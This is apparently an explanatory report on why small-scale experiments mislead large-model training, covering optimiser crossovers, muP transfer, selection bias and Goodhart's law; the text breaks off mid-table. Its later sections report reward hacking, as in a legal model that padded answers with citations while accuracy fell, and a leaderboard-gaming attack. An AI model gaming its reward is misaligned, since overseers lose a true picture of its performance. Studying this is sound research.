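Xiao (2024), in *Rethinking Conventional Wisdom in Machine Learning*, describes three crossovers in transformers trained on C4.

One example concerns how the learning rate should change with a model's width, which is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token. Xiao compared a constant rate of 2/1,024 with a rate of 2 divided by the width. Up to a width of 1,024, the two gave almost identical results, with the constant rate perhaps slightly ahead. In wider models, the width-dependent rate did better by a growing margin. This is barely a reversal, since the results in small models were nearly tied and gave no indication that the choice would matter.

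The constant rate had also made training unstable at a width of 3,072. Adding a normalisation step inside the attention layers removed the instability and improved the larger models. The width-dependent rate also removed the instability, and it still gave better results than the constant rate when both were used with the extra normalisation.

Another crossover involved weight decay. The models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, so larger ones trained on more text. A constant weight decay, tuned at a width of 512, did better in small models, while one that fell in proportion to 1/width did better in large models. Xiao attributes this to larger models training for more steps, so that a constant pull towards zero shrinks their parameters too much.

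The cause of the remaining reversal is unknown. Xiao's recipe rescaled the gradient, the raw adjustment that the optimiser receives, to a standard size at every step. It also used a different activation function, a wider middle section in each layer and four times the weight decay. At small scale this recipe lowered the loss and made the result less sensitive to the learning rate, but the ordinary recipe overtook it at about 2–3 × 10²⁰ operations. Because several things changed at once, gradient normalisation may not be the cause. The quadrupled weight decay is an obvious candidate, given the weight-decay crossover.

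Xiao also tested whether scaling laws would have predicted the crossover. Curves fitted to five runs of each recipe, up to 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, placed it at 4–5 × 10²¹ operations, more than ten times the compute at which it occurred. A developer using those curves to plan a run of 10²¹ operations would have chosen the wrong recipe, even though that run is only 25 times larger than the largest one in the fit.

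In two of these three cases, the ranking reversed because of how a setting changed with scale. Xiao concludes more generally that a good idea can fail at large scale because nobody adjusted its hyperparameters, while a rival's worse settings can make a poor idea succeed.

### Do newer optimisers lose their advantage?

The same problem is central to a long dispute about optimisers. AdamW, the standard choice for nearly a decade, treats every parameter separately. It divides each parameter's recent average gradient by that gradient's typical size, so all parameters move by roughly similar amounts. But most of a model's parameters are in large matrices, and newer optimisers use that structure. The average gradient of a matrix usually acts much more strongly in a few directions than in the rest. Muon replaces this average gradient with the nearest matrix that acts equally strongly in all directions.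 Shampoo and SOAP rescale the gradient using accumulated statistics on how its rows and columns vary together.

Developers of new optimisers have often claimed that their methods train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven optimisers on models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters and found that many of these claims relied on comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. In a widely copied recipe for models of about 100 million parameters, tuning the learning rate alone made AdamW up to twice as fast.

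They then tuned every optimiser by changing one hyperparameter at a time and keeping each change that helped. To compare the optimisers, they fitted a curve of AdamW's loss against training tokens and used it to estimate how many tokens AdamW would need to match each rival. AdamW needed about 1.4 times as many tokens as the best matrix-based optimisers in the smallest models, 1.3 times as many in models of around half a billion parameters and only 1.1 times as many at 1.2 billion. At that size Muon no longer improved the average benchmark score, scoring 67.0% against AdamW's 67.2%. A scaling law fitted to 16 runs predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter, which would reverse their ranking.

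But the steepest fall came where the tuning procedure changed. Up to 520 million parameters, Wen and colleagues searched for good settings directly. At 1.2 billion, they used a formula fitted to the best settings of the smaller models. They checked this formula with a full search at 1.2 billion only for AdamW, not for Muon. For AdamW, the formula's settings gave a loss at most 0.003 higher than the best settings the search found.

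A small tuning error could hide a large gain in compute efficiency, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, cite estimates that loss falls as slowly as C^−0.05, where C is compute. With that exponent, a 1.4-fold gain lowers the loss by 1.7% and a 1.1-fold gain lowers it by 0.5%, so the dispute is over roughly 1% of the loss.

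### How hyperparameter transfer works

Hyperparameter transfer means finding good settings on a small model and using rules to convert them for a large one, without further tuning. Greg Yang and Edward Hu derived the best-known rules, called the maximal update parameterisation, or muP. These rules are designed to keep the size of each layer's output, and the amount it changes in one training step, the same at every model width.

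A hidden layer of width n calculates each output as a sum over n inputs:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

At the start of training, the weights w are random, so positive and negative terms mostly cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Starting weights of typical size 1/√n therefore keep the output the same size in any model.

Training adjusts each weight according to the input it multiplies, so the n adjustments tend to push the output in the same direction instead of cancelling. If AdamW moves each weight by about the learning rate η, the output moves by about η × n. To keep that movement constant as the width n grows, η must fall as 1/n, so a learning rate of 0.008 at a width of 512 becomes 0.001 at a width of 4,096. Leaving it at 0.008 would move each output about eight times too far at every step.

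Other layers need different rules. The embedding table looks up one row per token and does not sum over the width, so its learning rate stays the same. The output layer starts with smaller weights, of size 1/n. Attention scores are divided by the number of terms in their sum, rather than by its square root, because training lines up those terms too.

The rule for adjusting the learning rate with width also depends on the optimiser. Muon limits the strength of a whole matrix update, so its learning rate for a square hidden matrix should not change with width. Applying AdamW's rule to Muon when scaling from a width of 512 to 4,096 would make its steps eight times too small.

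Qiu and colleagues applied these rules to models of 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters, trained on 20 tokens per parameter. They tuned each optimiser thoroughly at the smallest size, then scaled its learning rate by muP and reduced weight decay in proportion to 1/width, as Xiao had suggested. Muon, SOAP and Shampoo kept a gain of about 1.4 over AdamW at every size. When the team used the same learning rate and weight decay at every size, the gains quickly disappeared. When they gave Muon the scaling rule that suits AdamW, its gain at 1.4 billion parameters fell below 1.1. Doubling or halving the transferred settings never improved the larger models, so those settings were probably close to optimal.

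### The method or its tuning

A wrong scaling rule can therefore produce the same decline that Wen's team observed. This doesn't prove that their rule was wrong, because they fitted a separate formula for each optimiser and used larger batches and different data. Both teams may have measured correctly under their own conditions.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, provides better evidence. Normalisation layers largely cancel out the overall size of many weight matrices, so the effect of each step depends on how far it turns the matrix. A step of a given length turns a large matrix less than a small one. Weight decay controls the amount of turning indirectly, by limiting how large the matrices grow. The paper's modification, Hyperball, directly fixes the size of each matrix and of each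 step.

At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon with ordinary weight decay was about 10% faster than AdamW. With Hyperball, which controls the step size differently, Muon recovered much of its lost advantage. It was 20–30% faster than AdamW, and its lead grew in longer runs. However, Hyperball also helps Adam, cutting the number of steps on a public speed test from 5,625 to 4,875, so some of the 20–30% comes from Hyperball rather than Muon.

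The predicted reversal at 7 billion parameters has not shown up in larger runs. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments at NVIDIA with a 72-billion-parameter model that uses about 8 billion parameters for each token. Training it on a trillion tokens took about 5 × 10²² operations, more than eight times the compute of the run in the prediction. Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW despite using twice the batch size, which usually makes training less efficient per token. Muon also averaged higher on coding tests (63.5% against 59.0%) but scored lower on mathematics (80.8% against 84.0%).

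These runs don't measure the gain precisely, because the team matched the size of Muon's updates to AdamW's instead of tuning each optimiser separately. Still, large developers seem to find Muon worthwhile. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), Zhipu AI used it to pretrain GLM-5 and DeepSeek used it for DeepSeek-V4.

The evidence now suggests that tuning caused much of the decline in Muon's advantage and that a useful advantage remains in large models, though nobody has measured it at frontier scale against an equally well-tuned AdamW. A developer who can train the large model only once needs a scaling rule that works more than an explanation of the decline. The cause matters a good deal to researchers, because they can solve a tuning problem by finding a better rule in small models, as Qiu's team did, but tuning would not fix a method that works only at small scale.

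### Other ways to reorder the optimisers

Small experiments and large runs also differ in training length and batch size, and both can affect how optimisers rank. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi trained 124-million-parameter models with small batches. A version of Muon was best after one billion tokens, but AdEMAMix, a variant of AdamW with a longer memory, led in longer runs. Several other optimisers did badly with small batches and well with large ones. In Wen's 2025 tests, Muon led at up to four times the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but SOAP and another matrix-based optimiser, Kron, overtook it beyond that.

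The ranking of optimisers can also change during training as the learning rate falls. Checkpoints from unfinished runs worked well for ranking datasets in *DataDecide*, but Wen and colleagues warn against using them to compare optimisers.

The ranking may also depend on whether researchers compare optimisers on equal data or equal training time. Muon needs extra calculation at each step. In the small experiments of *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), it beat AdamW in every comparison on equal data, but AdamW led on language when both had equal time, because a standard implementation of Muon spent over half of the training time on the optimiser step. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) reports a similar result for diffusion transformers with 1.3 to 15 billion parameters. Muon kept its lead per step at all four sizes, but AdamW reached the same intermediate losses sooner. Better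 software can shorten the extra calculation, so the ranking on equal time may change even if the method stays the same.

### Where transfer rules stop working

muP's derivation lets the width grow while the dataset and the number of training steps stay fixed. It also assumes that the adjustments line up perfectly with the inputs. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, point out that none of this holds in practice and ask why the rules work anyway.

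Researchers compared muP with a standard set-up in which every layer's learning rate falls as 1/width. They tried all 16 combinations of the four differences between the two, using AdamW in models of up to about a billion parameters. Most of muP's benefit came from its learning rate for the embedding table. In the standard set-up the table learned too slowly, which made training unstable, and keeping its learning rate constant across widths was enough to match muP. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the smaller effects of the other changes are less certain.

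Weight decay remains a problem when larger models also train on more text. At 20 tokens per parameter and without weight decay, errors in the learning rate did relatively less harm as models became wider. This benefit shrank with stronger weight decay. Kalra and Barkeshli attribute this to the growing number of training steps, which muP's derivation ignores, and consider how to scale weight decay an open question.

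Even a valid rule for transferring hyperparameters may not save compute. Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, derive a condition under which it does. Suppose that at width n the best loss is about n^−α from its infinite-width limit, and the best hyperparameter is about n^−β from its own limit. The loss curve is roughly a parabola near the best setting, so a setting that is off by n^−β raises the loss by about n^−2β. Tuning a small model and transferring the result beats tuning at a single width if this increase shrinks faster than n^−α, which requires β > α/2.

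muP doesn't guarantee that. In an artificial problem with a two-layer network, the best learning rate shifted abruptly at a width of 8,192, and the rate that was best up to that point was clearly wrong for wider networks. Tuning on narrow networks would have given no warning. Real language models have behaved better so far, but Qiu and colleagues still advise fitting a correction on top of muP when the width changes by more than a factor of ten.

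### Data filters that suit one budget

Dataset rankings can also reverse as models grow, because a strict quality filter leaves less text. A long training run has to repeat that text, and the model learns less from it each time.

Suppose the best tenth of a 100-billion-token collection is worth twice the average per token, and each repetition of a text is worth 70% of the previous reading. With a training budget of 10 billion tokens, using only the best tenth gives twice the benefit of using the full collection. With 50 billion tokens, training goes through the best tenth five times, and its advantage falls to 11%. The full collection moves ahead at about 60 billion tokens and gives about 54% more benefit at 100 billion.

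Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) studied this trade-off in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, using models trained on pairs of images and captions. They found that high-quality data quickly lost value when repeated, so longer training eventually needed new data of lower quality. Their scaling laws estimate the value of each part of a dataset and how fast repetition reduces it, so a developer can choose a filter for a given compute budget.

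Tests on a small model with a small training budget tend to point to a filter that is too strict for the large run, because the small model repeats its text less often. The developer can avoid part of this error by shrinking the dataset along with the budget, so that both models repeat their text equally often.

### Reinforcement learning methods with different ceilings

In pretraining, the methods above often approach similar limits at slightly different speeds. In reinforcement learning the limits themselves can differ a lot. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how performance grows with compute, mostly by training a model of 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They describe the share of held-out problems solved by

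R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the score before this stage of training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Suppose two methods start from 20% and have B equal to 1. One has a ceiling of 50% and gets halfway there after 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 60% and takes 3,000 GPU-hours to get halfway.

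| GPU-hours | Fast method, ceiling 50% | Slow method, ceiling 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35.0% | 30.0% |
| 5,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 40,000 | 49.3% | 57.2% |

Any pilot shorter than 5,000 hours picks the method that ends up almost eight points behind.

Khatri's team found real reversals. Small-batch runs looked better early on, but larger-batch runs overtook them. Allowing the model to write up to 32,000 tokens per problem instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but raised the ceiling on its performance. Other choices changed the ceiling without hurting early performance. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%.

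The effect of a choice also depended on the rest of the recipe. After the researchers combined their best choices into one recipe, ScaleRL, going back to the less precise arithmetic made little difference in the 8-billion-parameter model, although it hurt a larger one. A change may therefore improve a strong recipe less than an experiment on a weak one suggests.

The fitted curves can predict a future crossover, but they can't be extrapolated nearly as far as in pretraining. The team fitted its longest run up to 50,000 GPU-hours and correctly forecast the result at 100,000. For a larger model, it extrapolated from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two to three times the fitted compute and continue the same run on the same model, so they don't test whether a small model can rank methods for a large one. Three repeated runs gave an error margin of about two points for the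 ceiling, which is small enough to detect the effect of arithmetic precision but too large to separate two nearly equal methods.

### Finding large-model failures in small models

Sometimes a method loses its lead because training becomes unstable in the large model. Teams have reported instabilities that never appeared in smaller models trained with the same hyperparameters, which seems to rule out studying them using small models.

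In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities* (2023), Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues reproduced two training failures seen in large models by raising the learning rate in small ones. In one, the scores that decide which earlier tokens the model attends to grow too large. In the other, the scores that the model converts into probabilities for its predictions drift away from the logarithms of those probabilities. Remedies that had worked in large models worked equally well in the small ones. In two cases, the researchers also predicted an instability before it occurred by tracking how the size of the model's internal signals and gradients changed with scale.

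Training a small model only at its best settings would not have revealed these problems. To find them, an experimenter has to test the small model outside the range of settings where it trains well, or record more than its final loss.

NVIDIA's experiments with SOAP contain a similar warning sign. The standard version saves time by updating its statistics only every few steps, and each update leaves out the current gradient. With very large batches, this made the loss of a 621-million-parameter model swing up and down early in training before it recovered. At 8 billion parameters, training diverged and ended much worse than with AdamW. Khona and colleagues fixed this by updating the statistics at every step with the current gradient, after which SOAP performed about as well as Muon. The fault was already visible in the smaller model's training curve, though its final loss alone might not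 have deterred anyone from using the standard version.

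## The error that comes from picking the best score

When a developer tests 25 datasets on a small model and keeps the top scorer, the winner is usually worse than its score suggested, even if the scores are unbiased. A dataset can come first because it is good or because its measurement error was favourable, and most winners benefit from both. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and showed that the selection itself causes it.

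Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three options, each with a true value of zero and a measurement error with a standard deviation of one. An option picked at random scores zero on average, but the highest of the three scores averages 0.85, entirely because of measurement error. The effect weakens when the true values differ. If they are one standard deviation apart, the highest score is too high by 0.54 on average, and if they are two apart, by 0.21. The last two figures come from the 2007 correction to the paper, which originally gave 0.22 and 0.05, far too low, because of a mistake in the simulation.

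### How much of the lead is real

Suppose the true values of the options follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that

score = true value + error

where the error follows its own bell curve, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of τ, and does not depend on the true value. An option with a high score could be an excellent one with no luck or a fairly good one with a lot of luck. Fairly good options are much more common, so the best estimate lies below the score:

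expected true value = score / (1 + τ²) = r² × score

Here r is the correlation between scores and true values. The developer picks the winner using only the scores, so the formula applies to the winner too.

For bell curves, the decision accuracy of about 80% that *DataDecide* found corresponds to a correlation of about 0.81. Then τ is 0.73 and r² is 0.65, so about two thirds of the winner's lead over the average option is real. The figures in the table are averages over many searches, each rounded separately.

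| Options tested | Winner's score | Winner's true value | True value of the best option | Overstatement | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.43 | 1.59 | 1.97 | 0.84 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 4.01 | 2.62 | 3.24 | 1.38 | 0.62 |

If one standard deviation is 2 points of accuracy, the highest-scoring of 25 datasets looks 4.9 points better than the average dataset but is really 3.2 points better. The truly best of the 25 is 3.9 points better than average. Searching 1,000 options still finds a much better one than searching 25, even though the winner's score overstates its quality by more.

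In *Valuing Winners*, a study of how to correct the results of randomised experiments, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the overstatement from the shortfall, which they call regret, because the two require different methods. A developer deciding whether a large run is worth its price needs to remove the overstatement. Only the shortfall matters when choosing which option to run, and multiplying every score by 0.65 doesn't change their order. In their simulations, picking the highest uncorrected score was the best way to keep the shortfall small.

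A biased proxy or a crossover can also make a winner disappoint. A bias that all options share cancels out of the ranking and does not grow with the number of options. A crossover can mislead even a developer who compares only two methods and measures both perfectly. Training the winning small model again with a new random seed helps to tell these problems from seed luck. If seed luck put the model first, its score will tend to drop. If the method suits small models but not large ones, the score will hold up and the method will disappoint at target scale.

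The error in the formula includes luck with random seeds and any advantage a dataset gives only to small models. A search for the best score favours both.

### Ranking the finalists

A proxy that ranks all the options well can be much worse at ranking the best few. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Options in the top tenth by score have similar scores, but luck still varies among them as much as before. If k is the standard deviation of the scores in the selected group divided by that of all the scores, the correlation within the group is

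r k / √(r²k² + 1 − r²)

For the top tenth of a bell curve, k is 0.41. A correlation of 0.80 over all options therefore falls to about 0.48 within the top tenth, and the share of pairs ranked correctly falls from about 80% to about 65%.

A weak correlation among finalists therefore isn't evidence that the proxy did a bad job of selecting them.

### When the largest errors decide the winner

With bell curves, testing more options always raises the winner's expected true value, because it is r times that of the truly best option, which rises too. This depends on how rare very large errors are. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa point out in their online post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* that fewer than 1% of the values more than four standard deviations above the mean of a bell curve are also more than five above it. One enormous error is therefore much rarer than a moderately large error combined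 with a good true value, so the highest scores usually come from that combination.

A distribution has light tails if extreme values become rare very quickly, as they do in the bell curve. In a heavy-tailed distribution, extreme values are common enough that a very high score is more likely to come from one huge error.

Suppose that one in a thousand of the options in a search also has an evaluation fault that adds a huge amount to its score. These faults vary so widely in size that the search picks the option with the largest one, whatever its true value.

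| Options tested | Winner's true value, ordinary errors | Winner's true value, with rare faults |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 2.03 | 1.84 |
| 1,000 | 2.62 | 0.96 |
| 10,000 | 3.12 | 0.00 |

With 10,000 options, at least one almost certainly has a fault, and picking the best score is no better than picking at random. A trial on 25 options would almost certainly have missed the problem, since there is a 98% chance that none of them has a fault.

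Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. Let V be the true value and X the error, and select only options whose score V + X is above a threshold t. As t rises, the expected true value of the selected options returns to the plain average if

- V and X are independent and V has a finite mean;
- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two independent errors have a very large sum, one of them usually accounts for nearly all of it;
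- large true values are sufficiently rarer than large errors: for some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

A companion theorem covers light-tailed errors. The expected true value grows without limit as selection gets stricter if the error X satisfies P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) → 0 as t grows, as it does for a bell curve, and the true value V is independent of X and has a finite mean but no upper limit. Heavy-tailed errors also do no lasting harm if the true values have even heavier tails, because the highest scores then come from options with exceptionally high true values.

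The title refers to Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A reader of the earlier post objected that "catastrophic" is a strong word for ending up where one started. Thomas and Kwa replied that the true score can end up lower than it started only if the errors depend on the true score.

Training experiments don't strictly meet the conditions of either theorem. Accuracy cannot exceed 100% and loss cannot fall below its minimum, so neither true values nor errors can be arbitrarily large. In practice, the outcome depends on how errors behave over the range that a search can reach. Random variation in a score averaged over thousands of questions should roughly follow a bell curve. A scoring bug, or test questions that have leaked into the training data, could add far more to a score than random variation does, and a large search has more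 chances to find one.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in reward models, which predict how highly people would rate a text. One such model's scores for 16,000 chatbot texts roughly followed a bell curve. That is reassuring about ordinary outputs but weak evidence about small training runs, which are a different kind of proxy.

The least plausible condition is that the error is independent of the true value. In small training runs, the error probably depends on what makes an option good or bad, as in the earlier example of a dataset full of quiz-like text. Kwa and colleagues give an example of how selection can fail without independence. Options with true values between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors, and all other options have none. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every true value. Yet very high scores come almost entirely from the middling options, because only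 their scores can exceed their true values. The expected true value of the selected option therefore never rises far above 1, however strong the selection.

### Selecting over and over

A developer who keeps improving one system picks the best-scoring version many times, often using the same test questions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) studies language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, the model writes four new versions, a program scores them on a small set of questions, and the best one replaces the current version if it scores higher.

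Their main proposition gives the average overstatement of the best candidate's gain in a single round with fresh questions:

overstatement = (1 − h²) × σ × κ

Here s is the standard deviation of the candidates' true gains, and e is the standard deviation of the errors specific to each candidate. Then σ² = s² + e², and h² = s²/σ² is the share of the variance that comes from true gains. κ is the average maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of candidates. It is 1.03 for four candidates and 1.77 for sixteen. For the 25 datasets above, the same formula gives 0.345 × 1.236 × 1.965 = 0.84.

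Suppose the true gains have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the error peculiar to each candidate has a variance of 0.08 on a single question, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong. That variance is within the range Hu and Tang found. With 16 questions, e is about 7.1 points and the overstatement is 5.9 points. With 256 questions, they fall to 1.8 and 0.6 points.

The candidates also share an error, because the program compares them all with the same current version. If that version scored too low on these questions by chance, the full shortfall is added to every candidate's measured gain. This doesn't change which candidate scores highest. Keeping only candidates with positive measured gains adds to the overstatement. Suppose a single candidate is truly worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the error in its measured gain. Its measured gain is right on average, but in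 the cases where the program keeps it, the measured gain is too high by an average of about 1.5 standard deviations.

Hu and Tang tested this with Qwen models on sorting questions by type, sorting bank customers' messages and solving school mathematics problems. They used 600 separate questions to measure real progress. After the first rewrite, 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements. When they picked the winner using 16 questions, its real lead over the average of the other candidates was 1% to 51% of its measured lead. For changes accepted in the first round, the statistical model predicted an average overstatement of 9.0 points, close to the actual 9.1, but it was off by several points in individual settings.

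In a study they registered in advance, Hu and Tang also compared rules for accepting a change. The greedy rule keeps any candidate that scores higher than the current version. The significance test requires a difference that would rarely arise by chance. Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half the questions and keeps it only if it also wins on the other half. The calibrated threshold shrinks the measured gains using data from an earlier pilot and keeps the best candidate if its shrunken gain is still positive. These are averages over four combinations of model and task, with eight runs each:

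| Rule and number of questions | Changes kept in 32 runs | Final score too high by | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy, 16 | 69 | 16.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Significance test, 16 | 3 | 4.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Select-then-confirm, 16 | 31 | 13.1 points | 5.6 points |
| Calibrated threshold, 16 | 50 | 15.9 points | 5.0 points |
| Greedy, 256 | 150 | 2.6 points | 11.8 points |

The significance test reduced the error mostly by accepting almost no candidates. None of the stricter rules produced larger real gains overall than the greedy rule, though the shortfalls of select-then-confirm and the calibrated threshold could be due to chance. Using 256 questions worked much better, but it required sixteen times as much evaluation per candidate, and nearly all the extra gain came from the question-sorting task.

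The calibrated threshold had done better when Hu and Tang tested decisions one at a time on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the greedy rule lost 0.47 points per decision and the threshold gained 0.28, mainly because the threshold accepted a change in 8% of decisions and the greedy rule in 44%. A full run reuses the same questions, and the current version won partly by luck on them. Later candidates have to beat its inflated score, which may make even the greedy rule quite strict. Hu and Tang call this lock-in, and their data are consistent with it but don't prove it.

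Drawing new questions every round would prevent lock-in, but in a small trial it reduced the real gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. The loop accepted 33 changes over three runs instead of 16.

GEPA, an existing program for improving instructions, also overstated its gains. When Hu and Tang started it from a strong instruction with 16 questions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. All these experiments select instructions, not training recipes, so the exact figures won't apply to training recipes. Training runs also vary with their random seed, and by the same formula this extra noise makes the overstatement larger.

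### Remedies and their costs

Shrinking the scores takes almost no compute, but the developer needs to know how noisy the scores are. Repeating small runs measures only the seed noise, so a correction based on repeats alone will shrink the scores too little. Estimating the rest of the error requires some runs at target scale. Berman and colleagues warn that corrections make an estimate more variable, so a developer may be unable to tell whether the winner beats the current recipe.

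Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are noisier than others. Suppose option A scores 3.0 in a single run with an error of 1, and option B scores 2.5 as the average of four such runs, which halves its error. If the true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, A's score shrinks to 1.5 and B's to 2.0, so B is the better choice.

Fresh test questions give a more reliable estimate of progress than shrinking the reported gains. In Hu and Tang's runs with 16 questions, the reported gains had a typical (root-mean-square) error of 15.5 points, which shrinking reduced to 10.7. Scoring only the first and latest versions on 64 questions that the loop never used for selection reduced the error to 5.7, which is still about as large as a typical gain. This used about a tenth of the loop's evaluation budget. The new questions also have to stay out of selection, because choosing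 the best finalist by its new score brings back a smaller version of the same error.

Fresh seeds help to the extent that seed noise caused the error. If it caused all of it, a developer who can afford 1,000 small runs could divide them in several ways:

| Options × runs of each | Winner's true value | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 × 1 | 2.62 | 1.38 |
| 500 × 2 | 2.70 | 0.71 |
| 200 × 5 | 2.61 | 0.28 |
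| 100 × 10 | 2.44 | 0.13 |

Testing 200 options five times each finds almost as good a winner as testing 1,000 options once each, and it gives the developer a far more accurate estimate of how good the winner is. Repeating runs only for the finalists takes even fewer runs. With 25 options, five new runs for each of five finalists take 25 runs, compared with 125 for repeating all the options.

Repeating a measurement doesn't remove errors that recur every time. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, simulated a scheme for matching refugees to cities in which no policy could do better than random assignment. A common evaluation method, which predicts employment with a fitted model, still estimated gains of around 60%. They also prove that using separate data to choose a policy and to evaluate it doesn't always solve the problem,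 because the models fitted to each set can have systematic errors. Similarly, a dataset that suits only small models will look as good in a second small run as in the first. Detecting this takes a larger model, and at the 44-fold compute gap in *DataDecide*, training one finalist at target scale takes as much compute as 44 small runs.

Testing fewer options is a poor remedy when errors are light-tailed. Going from 1,000 options to 25 reduces the overstatement from 1.38 to 0.84 but lowers the winner's true value from 2.62 to 1.59. Testing fewer makes more sense when rare faults are a danger or when the resources saved go towards better measurements.

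Choosing more varied options helps more. If the 25 options' true values were twice as spread out and the errors stayed the same, the overstatement would fall from 0.84 to 0.49, and the winner's true lead over the average would be 94% of the best option's lead, up from 81%. But the errors may not stay the same. A developer who measured the proxy's accuracy on variations of familiar datasets has little evidence about how the proxy will rank a very different dataset.

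## Optimising until the proxy stops tracking the target

Lucky errors make a search's winner perform worse than its score predicted, but some searches end with something worse than a less intensive search would have found. Charles Goodhart, a British economist, wrote in 1975 about monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People have since applied the term "Goodhart's law" so widely that its meaning has become vague. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that the term covers.

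### Four ways to lose the target

Regressional Goodhart is essentially the optimizer's curse. It occurs, for example, when a developer does one small training run on each of 25 datasets and keeps the dataset that scores best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable because any inexact measure has some error. It is usually mild, but *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if the errors are heavy-tailed enough, the proxy and the target can be negatively correlated among the top scores.

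Extremal Goodhart occurs when a search reaches options unlike any on which the developer checked the proxy. Suppose a developer finds that small models' scores track large models' scores when the training data contains 5% to 20% computer code. A search that can choose any share might settle on 70%. The proxy could fail there because the relationship between the scores was always curved, but too slightly to notice below 20%. It could also fail because something new happens at 70%, for example if the large run uses up the available code and has to repeat it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to that between interpolation and extrapolation, and describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate.

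Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the score in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Lawyers who reason carefully tend to reach the right answer and cite many cases, so citations and correctness are correlated in ordinary legal writing. Picking the ordinary answer with the most citations might therefore work fairly well. But when a model is trained to add citations, they no longer come from careful reasoning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes what looks like an example. During training, a legal model's proxy reward rose and its answers became 86 words longer, with more citations and legal jargon, but its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 points.

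Adversarial Goodhart involves another party with different aims. Suppose a developer pays outside suppliers according to how much their text raises a small model's quiz score. A supplier can earn more by adding text laid out like quiz questions, whether or not that text helps a large model. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of response to an incentive a cobra effect, after a story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones. Public rankings of models have the same weakness, and *BAITBENCH* (2026) mentions an attack that climbed a public leaderboard. Kaplan's objection to limits on pretraining loss is another example, since it concerns what companies would do once they knew about the limit.

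Repeating the small runs doesn't help with extremal, causal or adversarial Goodhart, because either the search has moved to options where nobody has checked the proxy, or someone has acted on the measurement itself.

### Measuring the rise and fall

The best-measured case involves reward models, which developers use to train chatbots because asking people to rate every answer would cost too much. The same cost makes it hard to tell when the training goes wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this cost by replacing the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and counting an answer as better if that model scored it higher.

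Gao and colleagues used the gold model to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised the answers of a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Reinforcement learning trains the language model to write answers that the proxy scores highly.

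To measure how far optimisation had gone, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original model and the optimised one. For each answer that the optimised model gives, one takes the logarithm of how many times likelier the answer has become, and the KL divergence is the average. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence. The gold score, set to zero for the original model, closely followed

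gold score = d(a − b d) for best-of-n, and

gold score = d(a − b ln d) for reinforcement learning.

Each method has its own fitted values of a and b. In both formulas, a is roughly the benefit per unit of distance at the start, and b determines how fast that benefit falls as the distance grows.

If a is 0.8 and b is 0.2 in the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2, where it equals a²/(4b) = 0.8.

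| Answers to choose from | Distance d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
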